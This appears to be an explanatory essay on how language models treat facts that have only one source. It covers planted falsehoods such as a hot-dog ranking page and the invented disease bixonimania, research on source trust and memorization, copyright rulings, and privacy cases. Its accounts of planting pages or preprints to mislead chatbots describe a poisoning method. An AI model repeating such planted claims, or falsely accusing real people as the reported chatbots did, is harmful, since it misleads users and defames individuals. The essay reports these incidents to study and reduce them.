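The speed suggests retrieval, because a search index can take in a new page within a day, but developers don't retrain a chatbot's weights that quickly. There were also no competing pages on the subject. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, calls such gaps in coverage "data voids" and describes an earlier case in which an AI Overview cited an April Fools' story about microscopic bees powering computers.

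Both companies' answers later changed. Gizmodo found that Google's AI Overview answered that "there are no prominent tech journalists known for competitive hot dog eating." When pressed for real information, ChatGPT traced the claim to "a single misleading or humorous source" and linked to Germain's page.

Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* tried to fool a chatbot by publishing a page that ranked her first, but it still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because other blogs and his own BBC article had repeated his claim, although the BBC article called it false. If he is right, even an article debunking a false claim can make the claim appear better supported.

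Letting models search and answer more freely can also lead them to repeat false claims that weren't meant as jokes. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* reports on tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Ten chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers on news topics in 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Between the two tests, developers had added web search and the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. The tests used known falsehoods, and some prompts tried to get around the models' safeguards, so ordinary users would probably see lower rates.

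### The invented disease

In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team planted a more serious falsehood by inventing bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They published two blog posts and then two preprints, with a made-up lead author at a made-up university. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI* that she chose a university because universities count as good sources in models' training data.

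The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes its participants as "made-up individuals" and thanks the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery". Otherwise it looks like an ordinary clinical trial, with an abstract, tables, p-values, a statement of ethical approval and a list of references.

By April 2024, chatbots were describing the invented disease bixonimania as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini attributed it to "excessive exposure to blue light", and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some of these answers were to questions that never named the disease, but when Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots suggested real conditions first.

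She designed the experiment to show how text gets into training data through Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. But the first blog post was only weeks old in April 2024, so the early answers probably came from retrieval. Later answers could have come from retrieval or training, and telling them apart would have required a model with search turned off and a known training cutoff, which the experiment didn't have.

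The disease then gained a second source. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a peer-reviewed study of 250 real patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), or dark circles around the eyes, cited a fake preprint and called bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". The study had no evidence of its own about bixonimania, so its likelihood ratio on that point was close to 1. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation nevertheless made the disease more credible to chatbots.

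The journal retracted the study in March 2026. The preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* on 10 April, nearly two years after posting it and three days after *Nature* exposed the hoax.

### Whether models learn which sources to trust

Pretraining could in principle teach a model to believe some sources more than others. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by replacing famous people's names with random strings. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions of the strings, such as "xyz" meaning Cleopatra, and on questions and answers about the renamed people. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other never did.

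The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, with the same tags but no questions. Afterwards it answered questions about the new names better if their definitions had the reliable tag. The tags had no meaning of their own, so the model must have learned the difference from how reliable each tag had been earlier in training. The effect was small but consistent. It became noticeable in models with about 1 billion weights and grew with model size.

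A drawback of this kind of trust is that a model can readily learn the rare mistakes of a usually reliable source. When the reliable tag was right only 95% of the time and the unreliable tag was wrong only 95% of the time, the model absorbed the reliable tag's occasional false definitions more than the unreliable tag's occasional true ones. The model also seems to keep no usable record of why it trusted a definition. In the main setup, classifiers applied to its internal activity couldn't identify which tag had introduced a name.

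The experiment used toy data, and it is still unclear why, on a more direct test, the model learned better from a tag it had never seen than from the reliable one. Obscure sources are also particularly hard to judge, because a model can learn a newsletter's track record only from claims that other documents confirm or contradict, and a newsletter full of single-source facts contains few such claims.

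*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to a source named in the prompt. Thirteen models answered questions with numerical answers, then answered again after being told that a real news outlet had given another figure, between a third and three times the true one. The models moved only slightly more toward figures from reliable outlets than toward figures from unreliable ones. An outlet's popularity affected their answers about twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much effect. Newer and larger models were better at accepting figures that improved on their first answers, but no better at distinguishing reliable sources from unreliable ones. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so current models may differ.

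This is compatible with the clear ranking that Schuster and colleagues found, because a model can favour newspapers over strangers and still be unable to tell a careful newspaper from a careless one. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) did find that models that read images as well as text had learned credibility judgments about particular news brands, but a county newsletter has no such brand. The study also covered only eight outlets and compared the models with a single rating service, whose standards are contested and centred on the English-speaking world.

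A model may also judge a source correctly and then ignore that judgment, a distinction that *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits to Ashkinaze and colleagues' benchmark. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gives an example. Two models answering four-choice questions were told that a predictor was right 25% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong option at random. Such a prediction has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so it should not change the answer, yet both models moved toward it. They did so even when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as 0%, which should have ruled out its choice. A simple remedy is to ask the model to rate the source before it answers, which improved results in Ashkinaze and colleagues' tests.

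### Single witnesses in history, law and news

People had to decide what to do with a lone witness long before there were language models, and they reached different answers.

Historians often have to rely on a single source. Pliny the Younger's letters are the only surviving eyewitness account of the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79. Historians accept most of what he describes, partly because evidence from the buried towns supports it, but they argue about details. The traditional date of 24 August comes from manuscripts of one letter, but many archaeologists now prefer October, partly because of a charcoal inscription found at Pompeii in 2018. A historian can attribute the account to Pliny and leave the date open.

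Legal systems differ on whether a criminal court can convict on the word of one witness. An old Roman law maxim holds that one witness is no witness, and Deuteronomy requires two or three witnesses. English law usually lets a jury convict on the word of one witness it believes. Scots law requires corroboration of the essential facts, and a treason conviction under the US Constitution requires two witnesses to the same overt act or a confession in open court.

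Newsrooms pay more attention to who the source is. The Associated Press generally wants more than one anonymous source, with rare exceptions for an authoritative person who gives very detailed information. A reporter can usually rely on a single named official or court record if the story identifies the source.

The rules conflict most sharply over what counts as a second source. In 2024, Scotland's High Court accepted that what a complainant said to someone else, in distress and soon after an alleged crime, could corroborate the complainant's testimony. A newsroom that wanted two sources would probably count the statement and the testimony as one. By Bayes' rule, the earlier statement adds some evidence, because a person is more likely to react that way if the crime happened, but it adds less than an independent witness would.

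For most single-source facts, a model is in the historian's position. It can report the date given in the newsletter, name the newsletter as the source, and leave open whether the date is right. The stricter rules suit claims that could ruin someone, such as an accusation of theft in the same newsletter, because naming the source isn't enough to prevent the harm.

### The objection that distrust silences people

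Many true things have only one written source because few people were in a position to write them down. A village's account of a flood, a minority language's name for a plant or a prisoner's description of a cell may appear in one document and never be confirmed. A model that discounts lone sources will discount these most and favour what institutions with large websites publish.

The experiments support this objection. Models that rank government agencies above individuals would tend to favor an official report over the account of a resident who saw the event. Schuster and colleagues themselves warn that marginalized people can be more credible than institutions on matters such as race and gender, and that institutional accounts can keep them from being heard. A source can also look institutional without being reliable, as the fake university showed.

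Under Bayes' rule, the lack of a second source is strong evidence against a claim only if a true claim would probably have produced one, so single-source claims should not all be discounted equally. Hardly anyone would write about the county's oldest footbridge. If there is a 95% chance of finding no other report even when the newsletter's claim is true, finding none lowers the claim's probability only from 69% to 68%. If the newsletter had instead reported an event that other papers would almost certainly have covered, with only a 5% chance of finding no other report if it had happened, finding none would lower the probability from 69% to 10%.

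The objection shows that models shouldn't assume a lone source is unreliable, but they can still tell readers when a claim has only one source. They must do this no matter who the source is. If fifty newspapers reprint a ministry's press release, the ministry is still the only source, and a model that labels the village's account but not the ministry's would add to the imbalance.

### What to check and how to word it

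Counting sources says little about a particular lone source. These signs say more:

| What to check | Raises trust | Lowers trust |
|---|---|---|
| How the writer could know | The writer was there, or names a record such as Haskett's invoice. | The claim has no stated origin. |
| What the writer gains | Nothing, or the claim is embarrassing to the writer. | The writer's own name or company comes first in a ranking. |
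| Who could have objected | Local readers knew the facts, and the newsletter prints corrections. | Nobody who read it could have known better. |
| Other details in the document | They agree with independent sources. | They are wrong or impossible. |
| Silence elsewhere | The matter was too small for others to report. | An international contest left no other trace. |

Several of these checks would have exposed the planted pages. *Bixonimania* gives the wavelength of blue light as 500–700 nanometres, which is green to red, and sorts patients into skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI. A model could catch both errors without knowing anything about the disease.

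When a lone source looks sound, the model can name it and add that it found no second one. "Reportedly" is too vague because it doesn't indicate how many documents support the claim, and "sources say" would be false because there is only one. If several pages repeat the claim, the model can write, "Several sites call it the county's oldest footbridge, but they all seem to rely on one newsletter article."

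Naming the source also lets a model answer when it couldn't honestly assert the claim itself. Suppose a model needs 75% confidence to assert something and is 69% confident that a footbridge is the oldest in the county. It can still say "The newsletter called it the oldest" if it is confident enough that the newsletter printed that.

Attributing a claim to its source is not always enough when the source looks false. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a test of media literacy for language models, requires a model to abstain rather than copy when its only source is untrustworthy. A better answer to a question about hot-dog champions is "I found no reliable record of such a contest." If the user asks about Germain's page, the model should describe the claim and explain why it is doubtful.

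A model answering from memory can write, "I believe a local newsletter gave 1958, but I don't know whether anyone has confirmed it."

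## Limiting word-for-word copying and the exposure of private details

A model that can state when the footbridge at Pell Creek opened may also reproduce the newsletter's sentence about it and other details from the page. Reciting the article could infringe its writer's copyright. If the article ended with the writer's home phone number, giving out the number could harm the writer even if it was correct. Models seldom recite ordinary prose that they trained on only once. The risk is higher if the document repeats itself, if training goes over the document many times, or if the model finds the page by searching.

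### Text that GPT-2 took from single pages

In early work on GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples, checked 1,800 that looked memorized, and confirmed with OpenAI that 604 contained text from the training data. Some of that text, such as the usernames of six people in an online chat, came from a single web page.

The researchers also list nine random strings of characters that GPT-2 had memorized, each from a single document that repeated it between 10 and 311 times. OpenAI had removed duplicate documents, but that doesn't remove repeats within a document. Training made about 12 passes over the data, so even the string that was repeated 10 times appeared about 120 times during training.

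One page listed links to Reddit discussions and repeated some of them many times, which allowed a closer test. Each link contained a random code that a model couldn't guess. When prompted with the text that came before the links, the largest GPT-2 model produced every link that appeared at least 33 times on the page, or about 400 exposures during training. It produced none of the listed links that appeared 17 times or fewer. The smallest model produced none of the links.

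GPT-2 also reproduced program code, in one case 1,450 lines, but almost always without the authorship notice, which was often in a separate file or above the code. Some of the text it memorized had since disappeared from the web. Deleting a phone number from a web page therefore doesn't remove it from a model that has already learned it.

Some GPT-2 samples combined memorized text about different people. One described the real murder of a woman in 2013 but named as the killer someone who died in the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting. No training document contained that accusation. A search for the copied passages would find real sources for both parts of the story, which could make it look well supported.

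### Copying under ordinary prompts

These tests were designed to find copying, so they don't show how often a user would come across it. Barmina and colleagues measured this in 2026 with a framework called PropMe. They gave three models different kinds of prompt, sampled ten outputs for each, and searched the full training data for matches. The table shows how many outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data. The ranges cover four pairings of a model with a training corpus.

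| What the model received | Outputs with a long copied stretch |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence from unseen text that resembles the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No text at all | 1.9–41.4% |

The models copied much less when prompted with ordinary sentences than with the openings of training documents. Even when given those openings, they produced the same document's next 50 tokens in only 1.0–2.2% of outputs, mostly for documents with duplicates. Most of the other long matches were with text elsewhere in the corpus.

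OLMo 3 had the highest figure, 41.4%, when given no prompt. The researchers inspected 100 matching outputs, and 72 were code or coding exercises. Across the models, the text copied without a prompt was mostly licences, code, templates and standard notices.

Some of the copied text, however, occurred only once in the corpus. A model called Comma copied such text in 6.6% of its unprompted outputs and in 5.1% of its outputs when prompted with the opening of a document. For a related model tested on Danish text, the corresponding figures were 4.6% and 3.8%. These figures may overstate how often the models repeat one writer's prose, because a passage can be unique as a whole and still consist mostly of standard text, like a licence with one company's name in it.

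The study covered only pretrained models, and post-training could raise or lower the rates. It also left out prompts that name a document's subject, title or author without quoting it, such as a question about the footbridge at Pell Creek.

### Memory or predictable wording

A match with the training data doesn't prove that the model memorized the text. Many writers would follow "Cross the footbridge and" with "turn left", and so would a model that had never trained on a hiking guide containing those words.

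In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) distinguish memorization from ordinary prediction by running the same test on similar text that the model can't have memorized. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether its most likely continuation matched the real one.

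| Length of the continuation | Matches on training text | Rate expected on unseen text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

For 10-token continuations, the match rate on training text was 7.54%, and about 24% of that rate would be expected without memorization. A study that tested only training passages would have counted all of these matches as memorized. For 50-token continuations, the expected rate is close to zero, and the single match behind it turned out to be text from the training data.

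The same comparison can test a particular passage. A tester scores the passage by the probability the model gives it, scores N similar unseen passages in the same way, and calculates

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

Suppose a tester compares the footbridge article with 99 articles that the newsletter printed after the model's cutoff. If none of them scores as high, p is 1/100. An article the model had never trained on would score this high at most 1% of the time, so the result is good evidence of memorization. A tester who checked 1,000 unseen articles this way should still expect about ten false alarms. The 99 articles must also be new text, because an anniversary reprint of the 1958 story would belong with the training text.

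Short strings can still be good evidence if they are hard to predict. The 24% figure is for encyclopedia prose. A model that had never trained on the writer's phone number would have almost no chance of guessing its ten digits in order, so one correct number would be stronger evidence than a ten-token match in a sentence about a bridge.

Some researchers dispute that extracting a passage from a model shows the model memorized it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out that people can get a model to output almost any string, and that a model can answer a sum it has never encountered. When they trained small models on enough text without duplicates, the models completed training passages and unseen ones at almost the same rate. They concluded that all the successful completions came from general skill at predicting text. Cooper and colleagues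 reply that this conclusion is too strong, because a negative result from one method doesn't rule out a properly calibrated positive result from another. Both sides need the unseen passages to interpret the result.

A model can also memorize text that it would practically never produce. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, using a later book by the same author for comparison. Some of those passages had probabilities as low as about 10⁻²¹, so a user would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of producing one of them once. The model was likely to reproduce only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage.

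### Repetition, dilution and timing

Many web pages quote the bestseller *The Da Vinci Code*, so researchers can't use it to learn what happens to text with few copies. For that, they have to control the number of copies themselves. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) added book passages, invented biographies and other texts to the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, randomly assigning each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

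The 8-billion-weight model gave Wikipedia passages that appeared four times a clearly higher probability than unseen passages, but it didn't recite more of them. Recitation began to increase at 16 copies. For short answers, a single copy could still have an effect, and accuracy rose on three of the sets of test questions after the models had trained on a question just once.

Models also memorized less from the same number of copies when they trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Sixteen copies are on average about 6 billion tokens apart in the smaller corpus and 31 billion apart in the larger one, so what a model memorizes from one copy has more time to fade before the next.

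The final 1-billion-weight model hadn't memorized the added texts when they appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it memorized more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend putting sensitive text early in training. If a county newsletter is placed early for this reason, the model will probably forget the footbridge's opening year along with the writer's phone number.

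### Whether unusual text is at greater risk

A document that is the only source for a fact may contain names and words that appear almost nowhere else. Morris and colleagues found that the documents with the rarest words were typically the ones a model memorized most. Of the model's twenty most memorized sequences, 17 contained text in languages other than English, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese sequence in full when given only its first token.

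That model had only 20 million weights, and the researchers deliberately trained it on more text than it could store. The text was meant to be English, so a line of Japanese was far more unusual for that model than a carpenter's surname would be for a commercial one.

Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, found that models with 0.1 to 6 billion weights memorized structurally complex passages less often than simpler ones when the passages had fewer than ten copies in the training data. He scored complexity with a geometric measure of how varied the text is. A website's privacy policy scored 2.08, and a description of hippos and small boats on an African lake scored 9.07.

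Both results can be true, since a passage can contain rare words and still have a simple structure. The second study used larger models and more ordinary text, so it is probably the better guide to a newsletter article. Its result suggests that the model would be more likely to reproduce the newsletter's subscription notice word for word than the story about the bridge.

### What reduces copying

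#### Removing duplicates

Katherine Lee and colleagues reported in 2022 that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorized passages about a tenth as often. In the same year, Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel found that models generated a sequence with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. Removing duplicates is therefore the obvious first step, but it doesn't help with a document that already has only one copy, unless the developer also removes repeats within it. Removing every duplicate may also make models hallucinate more, as Miao and Kearns argued.

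#### Skipping tokens in training

Developers can also change what the model learns from each document. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, describe Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland that used a method called Goldfish loss. The training procedure leaves about one token in 50 out of the loss:

L(θ) = −(1/|G|) Σ Gᵢ log f(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

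Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens that aren't skipped. The model still reads the skipped tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Whether a token is skipped depends on a fixed calculation on the 50 tokens before it, so the same tokens are skipped every time a passage appears.

A passage of 500 tokens has about ten gaps. If the model can predict each missing token 70% of the time, it gets all ten right in about 3% of attempts, and a wrong prediction can make the rest of its output differ from the original. The method seldom prevents the model from learning a fact. If "1958" is one token, there is about a 2% chance that the model is never trained to predict it from the newsletter's sentence.

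To test the method, Hernández-Cano and colleagues added passages from old books to the training data up to 128 times. They asked the models to continue the passages and measured the overlap with the real text on a scale from 0 to 1. For the model with 70 billion weights, the overlap was 0.178 for books it hadn't trained on and 0.188 for passages it had trained on 128 times. The method hardly reduced the models' general performance.

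Of 10,672 passages, 22 failed, with an overlap of 0.7 or more, and all 22 came from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, the US Constitution and the Bible. The web has many copies of these works with different line breaks, which move the gaps, so the model learns from one copy what is left out of another. A newsletter article with no other copies doesn't have this problem, but machine-made rewrites of the article could bring it back.

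It is harder to say how much of the success is due to the skipped tokens, because there was no otherwise identical 70-billion-weight model trained without skipping. Dilution probably helped too, since Apertus trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest Hubble run. The results also complicate the advice about timing. Among the most memorized passages, those added in the first 9 trillion tokens seemed to be retained better than those added later, although the two sets may have differed in difficulty.

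#### Filtering the output

An output filter compares a model's answer with an index of existing text and blocks long matches before the user sees them. GitHub's coding assistant, for example, has an optional filter that compares suggestions of about 150 characters with public code. Daphne Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2022 that even a filter that catches every exact match lets near-copies through.

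A filter with its length setting at 50 tokens would let through the newsletter's entire 17-word sentence about the footbridge. But a much shorter setting would block common phrases, book titles and legitimate quotations.

#### Putting the answer in new words

A model can avoid most copying by stating facts, such as a date or a builder's name, in its own words. Post-training can reward this, and a user who asks about a fact loses nothing.

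Paraphrasing the training documents is riskier. Wei and colleagues trained some models on reworded biographies instead of exact copies. Given only a person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model recalled private details better after training on many rewordings than after training on the same number of identical copies. Rewording a newsletter article could therefore make a model less likely to recite it but more likely to give out the phone number at the end.

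Changes to training also can't help when a model searches, because the newsletter's full text is then in the prompt and the model can copy it even if it learned little of it in training. A filter that checks only the training data would miss a page published last week, so it should check the retrieved pages too.

### Copyright in memorized wording

Copyright protects how the newsletter's writer told the story, but not the date. A court therefore has to decide whether a model that can reproduce protected text contains a copy of it or makes one only when it outputs the text.

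On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright in the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT returned in response to simple prompts. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had brought the case. The court found that the lyrics were too long and complex for ChatGPT to have reproduced them by coincidence. It held that the model's weights contained copies in the legal sense, and that showing the lyrics to users was a further infringement. German law lets developers copy works to analyse them, but the court found that this exception doesn't cover lasting memorization. It held OpenAI, rather than the users who had typed the prompts, responsible for the outputs. The judgment was open to appeal, and OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps.

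A week earlier, the High Court in London had taken a different view in Getty Images' case against Stability AI. It held that the weights of Stability's image generator were not an infringing copy under UK law because they didn't store the images.

In the United States, a federal judge ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic's use of lawfully bought books to train its models was fair use. The authors who sued hadn't alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies, and the judge noted that Anthropic had put filtering software between the model and its users to prevent this. Filtering a model's output can therefore matter in court as well as to the writer whose work might be copied.

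Song lyrics appear on many websites, so the Munich case doesn't show that a model would memorize a newsletter. But if a model did return the footbridge article in response to a simple question, the same argument could apply, because the argument didn't depend on how many copies were in the training data. It is less clear how it applies to text that a model has memorized but would need billions of attempts to produce. The court had a much easier case because GEMA got the lyrics from ordinary chatbot answers.

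A model can answer a question about the bridge without testing these limits by giving the facts in new words and quoting a phrase only if the user needs the exact wording. Changing a few words in each sentence isn't a safe way to retell a whole article, because copyright can also cover its structure and other expressive choices.

### Private details from a single page

Rewording a passage doesn't protect a phone number in it. GPT-2 gave one person's correct full name, postal address, email address, and phone and fax numbers, which the person had posted as contact details for a software project. Carlini and colleagues argue that repeating public information can still violate privacy if it is repeated outside the setting where the person shared it.

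European law recognizes something similar for search engines. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a Spanish man. Searches for his name brought up newspaper notices from 1998 about the forced sale of his property to pay debts. The notices were accurate, and the newspaper had published them lawfully and could keep them online. The court held that people can nevertheless ask a search engine to remove such links from the results for their name, unless the public has a strong enough interest in finding them.

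Developers try to remove private details before training because a phone number is harder to remove from a trained model than a link is from a search engine. Apertus's developers filtered out personal information and removed older copies of pages from sites that had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025. Filters for personal information can recognize an email address by its pattern, but they have more trouble with health details in ordinary prose, such as "She has been ill since the spring."

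How much private information a model reveals depends on what the user already knows. In the Hubble experiment, invented biographies listed details such as a birthday, a university and an email address. After training on 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-weight model trained on the smaller corpus supplied a missing detail almost every time if the tester provided most of the others. It did much worse when the tester provided only a name. Some kinds of detail were also easier to recover than others, so a test that fails to recover someone's email address doesn't show that their occupation is safe.

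### False stories about real people

In Europe, people can demand that an organization correct or erase false personal data about them. The privacy group noyb has used this right against OpenAI. Its first complaint, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date, and that it could block answers about the person but not the date alone.

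A second complaint, in March 2025, concerned a private citizen in Norway. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his children and gone to prison for 21 years. This was false, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb argued that a general warning about mistakes doesn't excuse a false accusation. OpenAI said the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT that couldn't search the web. noyb replied that the falsehood might still be in the model.

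Searching doesn't always prevent such stories. In 2024 a German court reporter found that Microsoft's Copilot, which searches, falsely described him as a child abuser and a fraudster. He had reported on trials for those crimes, so his name appeared next to them in his own articles. Copilot also gave his address and phone number. Something similar could happen to the newsletter's writer if one of the articles was about a theft.

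Blocking a name prevents a model from repeating a false story about someone, but it also prevents true answers about that person and anyone else with the same name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write certain names, including that of an Australian mayor it had falsely described as a convicted criminal.

A better rule would look at the detail and the reason for the question. Suppose the newsletter contains everything in this table.

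| What the newsletter printed | What a model can reasonably do |
|---|---|
| Orrin Haskett built the footbridge. | State it and name the newsletter. |
| The writer's home phone number | Leave it out, and suggest contacting the newsletter's office. |
| A claim that a named neighbour stole timber from the site, with no charge or trial | Leave it out of answers about the neighbour. If a historian asks about the dispute, describe it without the name. |
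| A county commissioner gave the timber contract to a relative. | Report it as the newsletter's claim, because it concerns how an official used public money. |
| An obituary that names Haskett's surviving children | Use what it says about his work, and don't help a stranger locate the children. |

Rules like these go too far if they make a model refuse every question about a named person. That would protect the commissioner as well as the neighbour, and a single local report may be the only public record of what an official did. Obituaries are also difficult, because the last paragraph is usually about living people. EU data protection law generally doesn't cover the dead, so it would leave a model free to discuss Haskett, but not necessarily the people in that paragraph.

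## Crediting a sole source while still answering

Suppose a user asks when the footbridge at Pell Creek opened, and the only source for the date is the Tenney County newsletter. A chatbot that answers "1958" gives the user what they wanted but no reason to visit the newsletter, so the writer who looked up the date gets neither a reader nor recognition. That whole loss falls on one source, whereas the loss from naming the capital of France is spread over thousands of pages.

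### What the law, scholarship and the reader each require

Copyright protects the newsletter's wording but not the date. The leading American case is *Feist v. Rural* (1991). Feist Publications copied a telephone company's listings into a regional phone book after the company, Rural, refused to license them. Four invented entries that Rural had planted to catch copiers appeared in Feist's book. The US Supreme Court still ruled for Feist, holding that nobody can own facts such as names and phone numbers, however much work it took to collect them. Copyright can cover an original selection or arrangement of facts, but Rural's alphabetical list wasn't original enough.

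American courts have treated research the same way. The reporter Gene Miller spent more than 2,500 hours on a book about a kidnapping, and a studio made a television film of the story. In 1981 an appeals court overturned the verdict for Miller because the trial judge had told the jury that copyright protects research. European law gives people who compile databases more protection. For 15 years they can stop others from extracting a substantial part of the contents, but the year one bridge opened would hardly ever count as substantial.

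Scholars have a stricter rule. The US government's policy on research misconduct defines plagiarism as taking another person's "ideas, processes, results, or words" without appropriate credit. A historian who reworded the newsletter's finding and presented it as original research would comply with copyright law but still commit plagiarism. Common knowledge needs no citation, but a fact stated in only one document is far from common knowledge.

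This rule may not apply to a chatbot, which answers questions rather than publishing research under its own name. A reference librarian may be a closer comparison. Librarians don't claim to have discovered what they look up, but they usually name the book they found it in, mainly so the reader can check it.

A model can meet its practical duty to the reader by linking to any page that supports the claim. It also owes scholarly credit to whoever found the fact, and a link to a copy doesn't provide that.

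| What the model does | Copyright | Credit to the finder | The reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the year in its own words, with no source | No problem | No | No |
| Gives the year and links to a tourist site's copy | No problem | No | Yes |
| Gives the year and names the newsletter, which is offline | No problem | Yes | With some effort |
| Recites the whole article and names the newsletter | Possible infringement | Yes | Yes |

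The last row shows that naming a source doesn't excuse copying its wording. Courts disagree about text stored in a model's weights, as the German case over song lyrics showed, but that dispute is about wording too.

### How much credit to give

Some people would credit every sole source. Naming the newsletter takes a few words, and without readers it may close, and then nobody will look up the next bridge. The economist Baker (2026) makes a similar argument about science in *AI Didn’t Steal the Mathematician’s Work, Sam Altman Did*. If someone at a seminar sees how to finish the speaker's proof, they are expected to tell the speaker, who then thanks them in the paper or adds them as an author. Baker thinks if AI companies ignore this norm, researchers will stop giving open seminars and posting early drafts.

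The argument depends on people sharing their work because they expect credit. That is plausible for mathematicians, who need recognition for their careers, but the newsletter's writer may mostly want the neighbours to know about the bridge.

Under a narrower rule, a model would credit only findings that took work or judgement. A newsletter that prints the date of a bake sale is passing on a notice, while a writer who dates a bridge by comparing an invoice with old council minutes has drawn a conclusion that could be wrong. This rule also keeps answers readable, because readers who see a credit after every clause will soon skip them all. But a model can't tell from the date "1958" alone whether the writer spent a month in the archive or read it off a plaque. A model with the article open can look for signs of research, such as a mention of the invoice, but a model answering from memory usually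 can't.

Others hold that models should answer freely because facts belong to everyone. This gives a model no reason to leave out the name of a newsletter it has just read, since naming it takes the fact away from nobody. But the case for answering without credit is strong when the source is unknown. People have always repeated what they learned without tracking where they heard it, and the newsletter's writer probably relied on unnamed neighbours. If models had to give credit in order to answer, one that recalled the year but not the newsletter would have to stay silent, which would most harm people who can't get to the county archive.

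### Visits to the pages behind the answers

The Pew Research Center tracked 68,879 Google searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15% when it didn't. They clicked on a source linked inside the summary in 1% of visits with a summary.

Pew's comparison was observational. Google is more likely to show a summary for some kinds of question than for others, and people may click less on those anyway. Google also disputed the method. Still, a fall of almost half is large, and other evidence also suggests that direct answers reduce visits. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human visits to Wikipedia had fallen by about 8% from the year before, and attributed this partly to search engines and chatbots that answer directly.

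Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, compared how many pages AI developers collected with how many visitors they sent back. In June 2025, Google's crawler fetched about 14 pages for each visitor Google referred. The figure was about 1,700 for OpenAI and 73,000 for Anthropic. These ratios somewhat overstate the imbalance because visits from a chatbot's app often don't show where they came from.

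Fewer visits to a source could eventually lead it to publish fewer new facts. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found in 2024 that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Lack of credit may not have been the cause, since programmers who could ask a chatbot had less need to post questions. Whatever the cause, fewer posts leave later models with fewer new answers to learn from.

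None of these studies covers anything like a county newsletter. A publication with thirty online readers a month has few visits to lose and might gain some if a chatbot named it. This would be easy to test by having a chatbot name small publications in half of its answers and counting the visits.

### Paying for facts

Licensing deals mostly go to publishers large enough to negotiate them. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. A county newsletter would have to rely on schemes that any site can join, and these pay by use.

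In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing a system that lets websites charge AI crawlers for each page. If the newsletter charged one cent, a developer who fetched the footbridge article once for training would owe one cent, however many users the model later told about the bridge. In August 2025 Perplexity introduced a $5 monthly subscription that passes 80% of the money to participating publishers. If a subscriber's answers cited 400 pages in a month and each citation earned an equal share, the newsletter would get one cent per citation.

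The start-up ProRata shares half the revenue from its answer engine with publishers, based on how much it estimates each contributed. This estimate is feasible when the engine has retrieved the publishers' pages. If a model answers from memory, the estimate would depend on tracing the answer to training documents, and tracing often ranks other documents above the one that states the fact.

If sources are paid each time a model cites them, a historian whose newsletter is the only source on a footbridge will never earn much, because people seldom ask about the footbridge. Unless the newsletter can set its own price, it earns no more per citation than a source that repeats common knowledge. Recognition is probably worth more than the money to small sources like this.

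### What the developers' rules cover

Developers could settle part of this in the documents that describe how they want their models to behave. So far, the best-known of these documents contain more about uncertainty and copying than about crediting sources.

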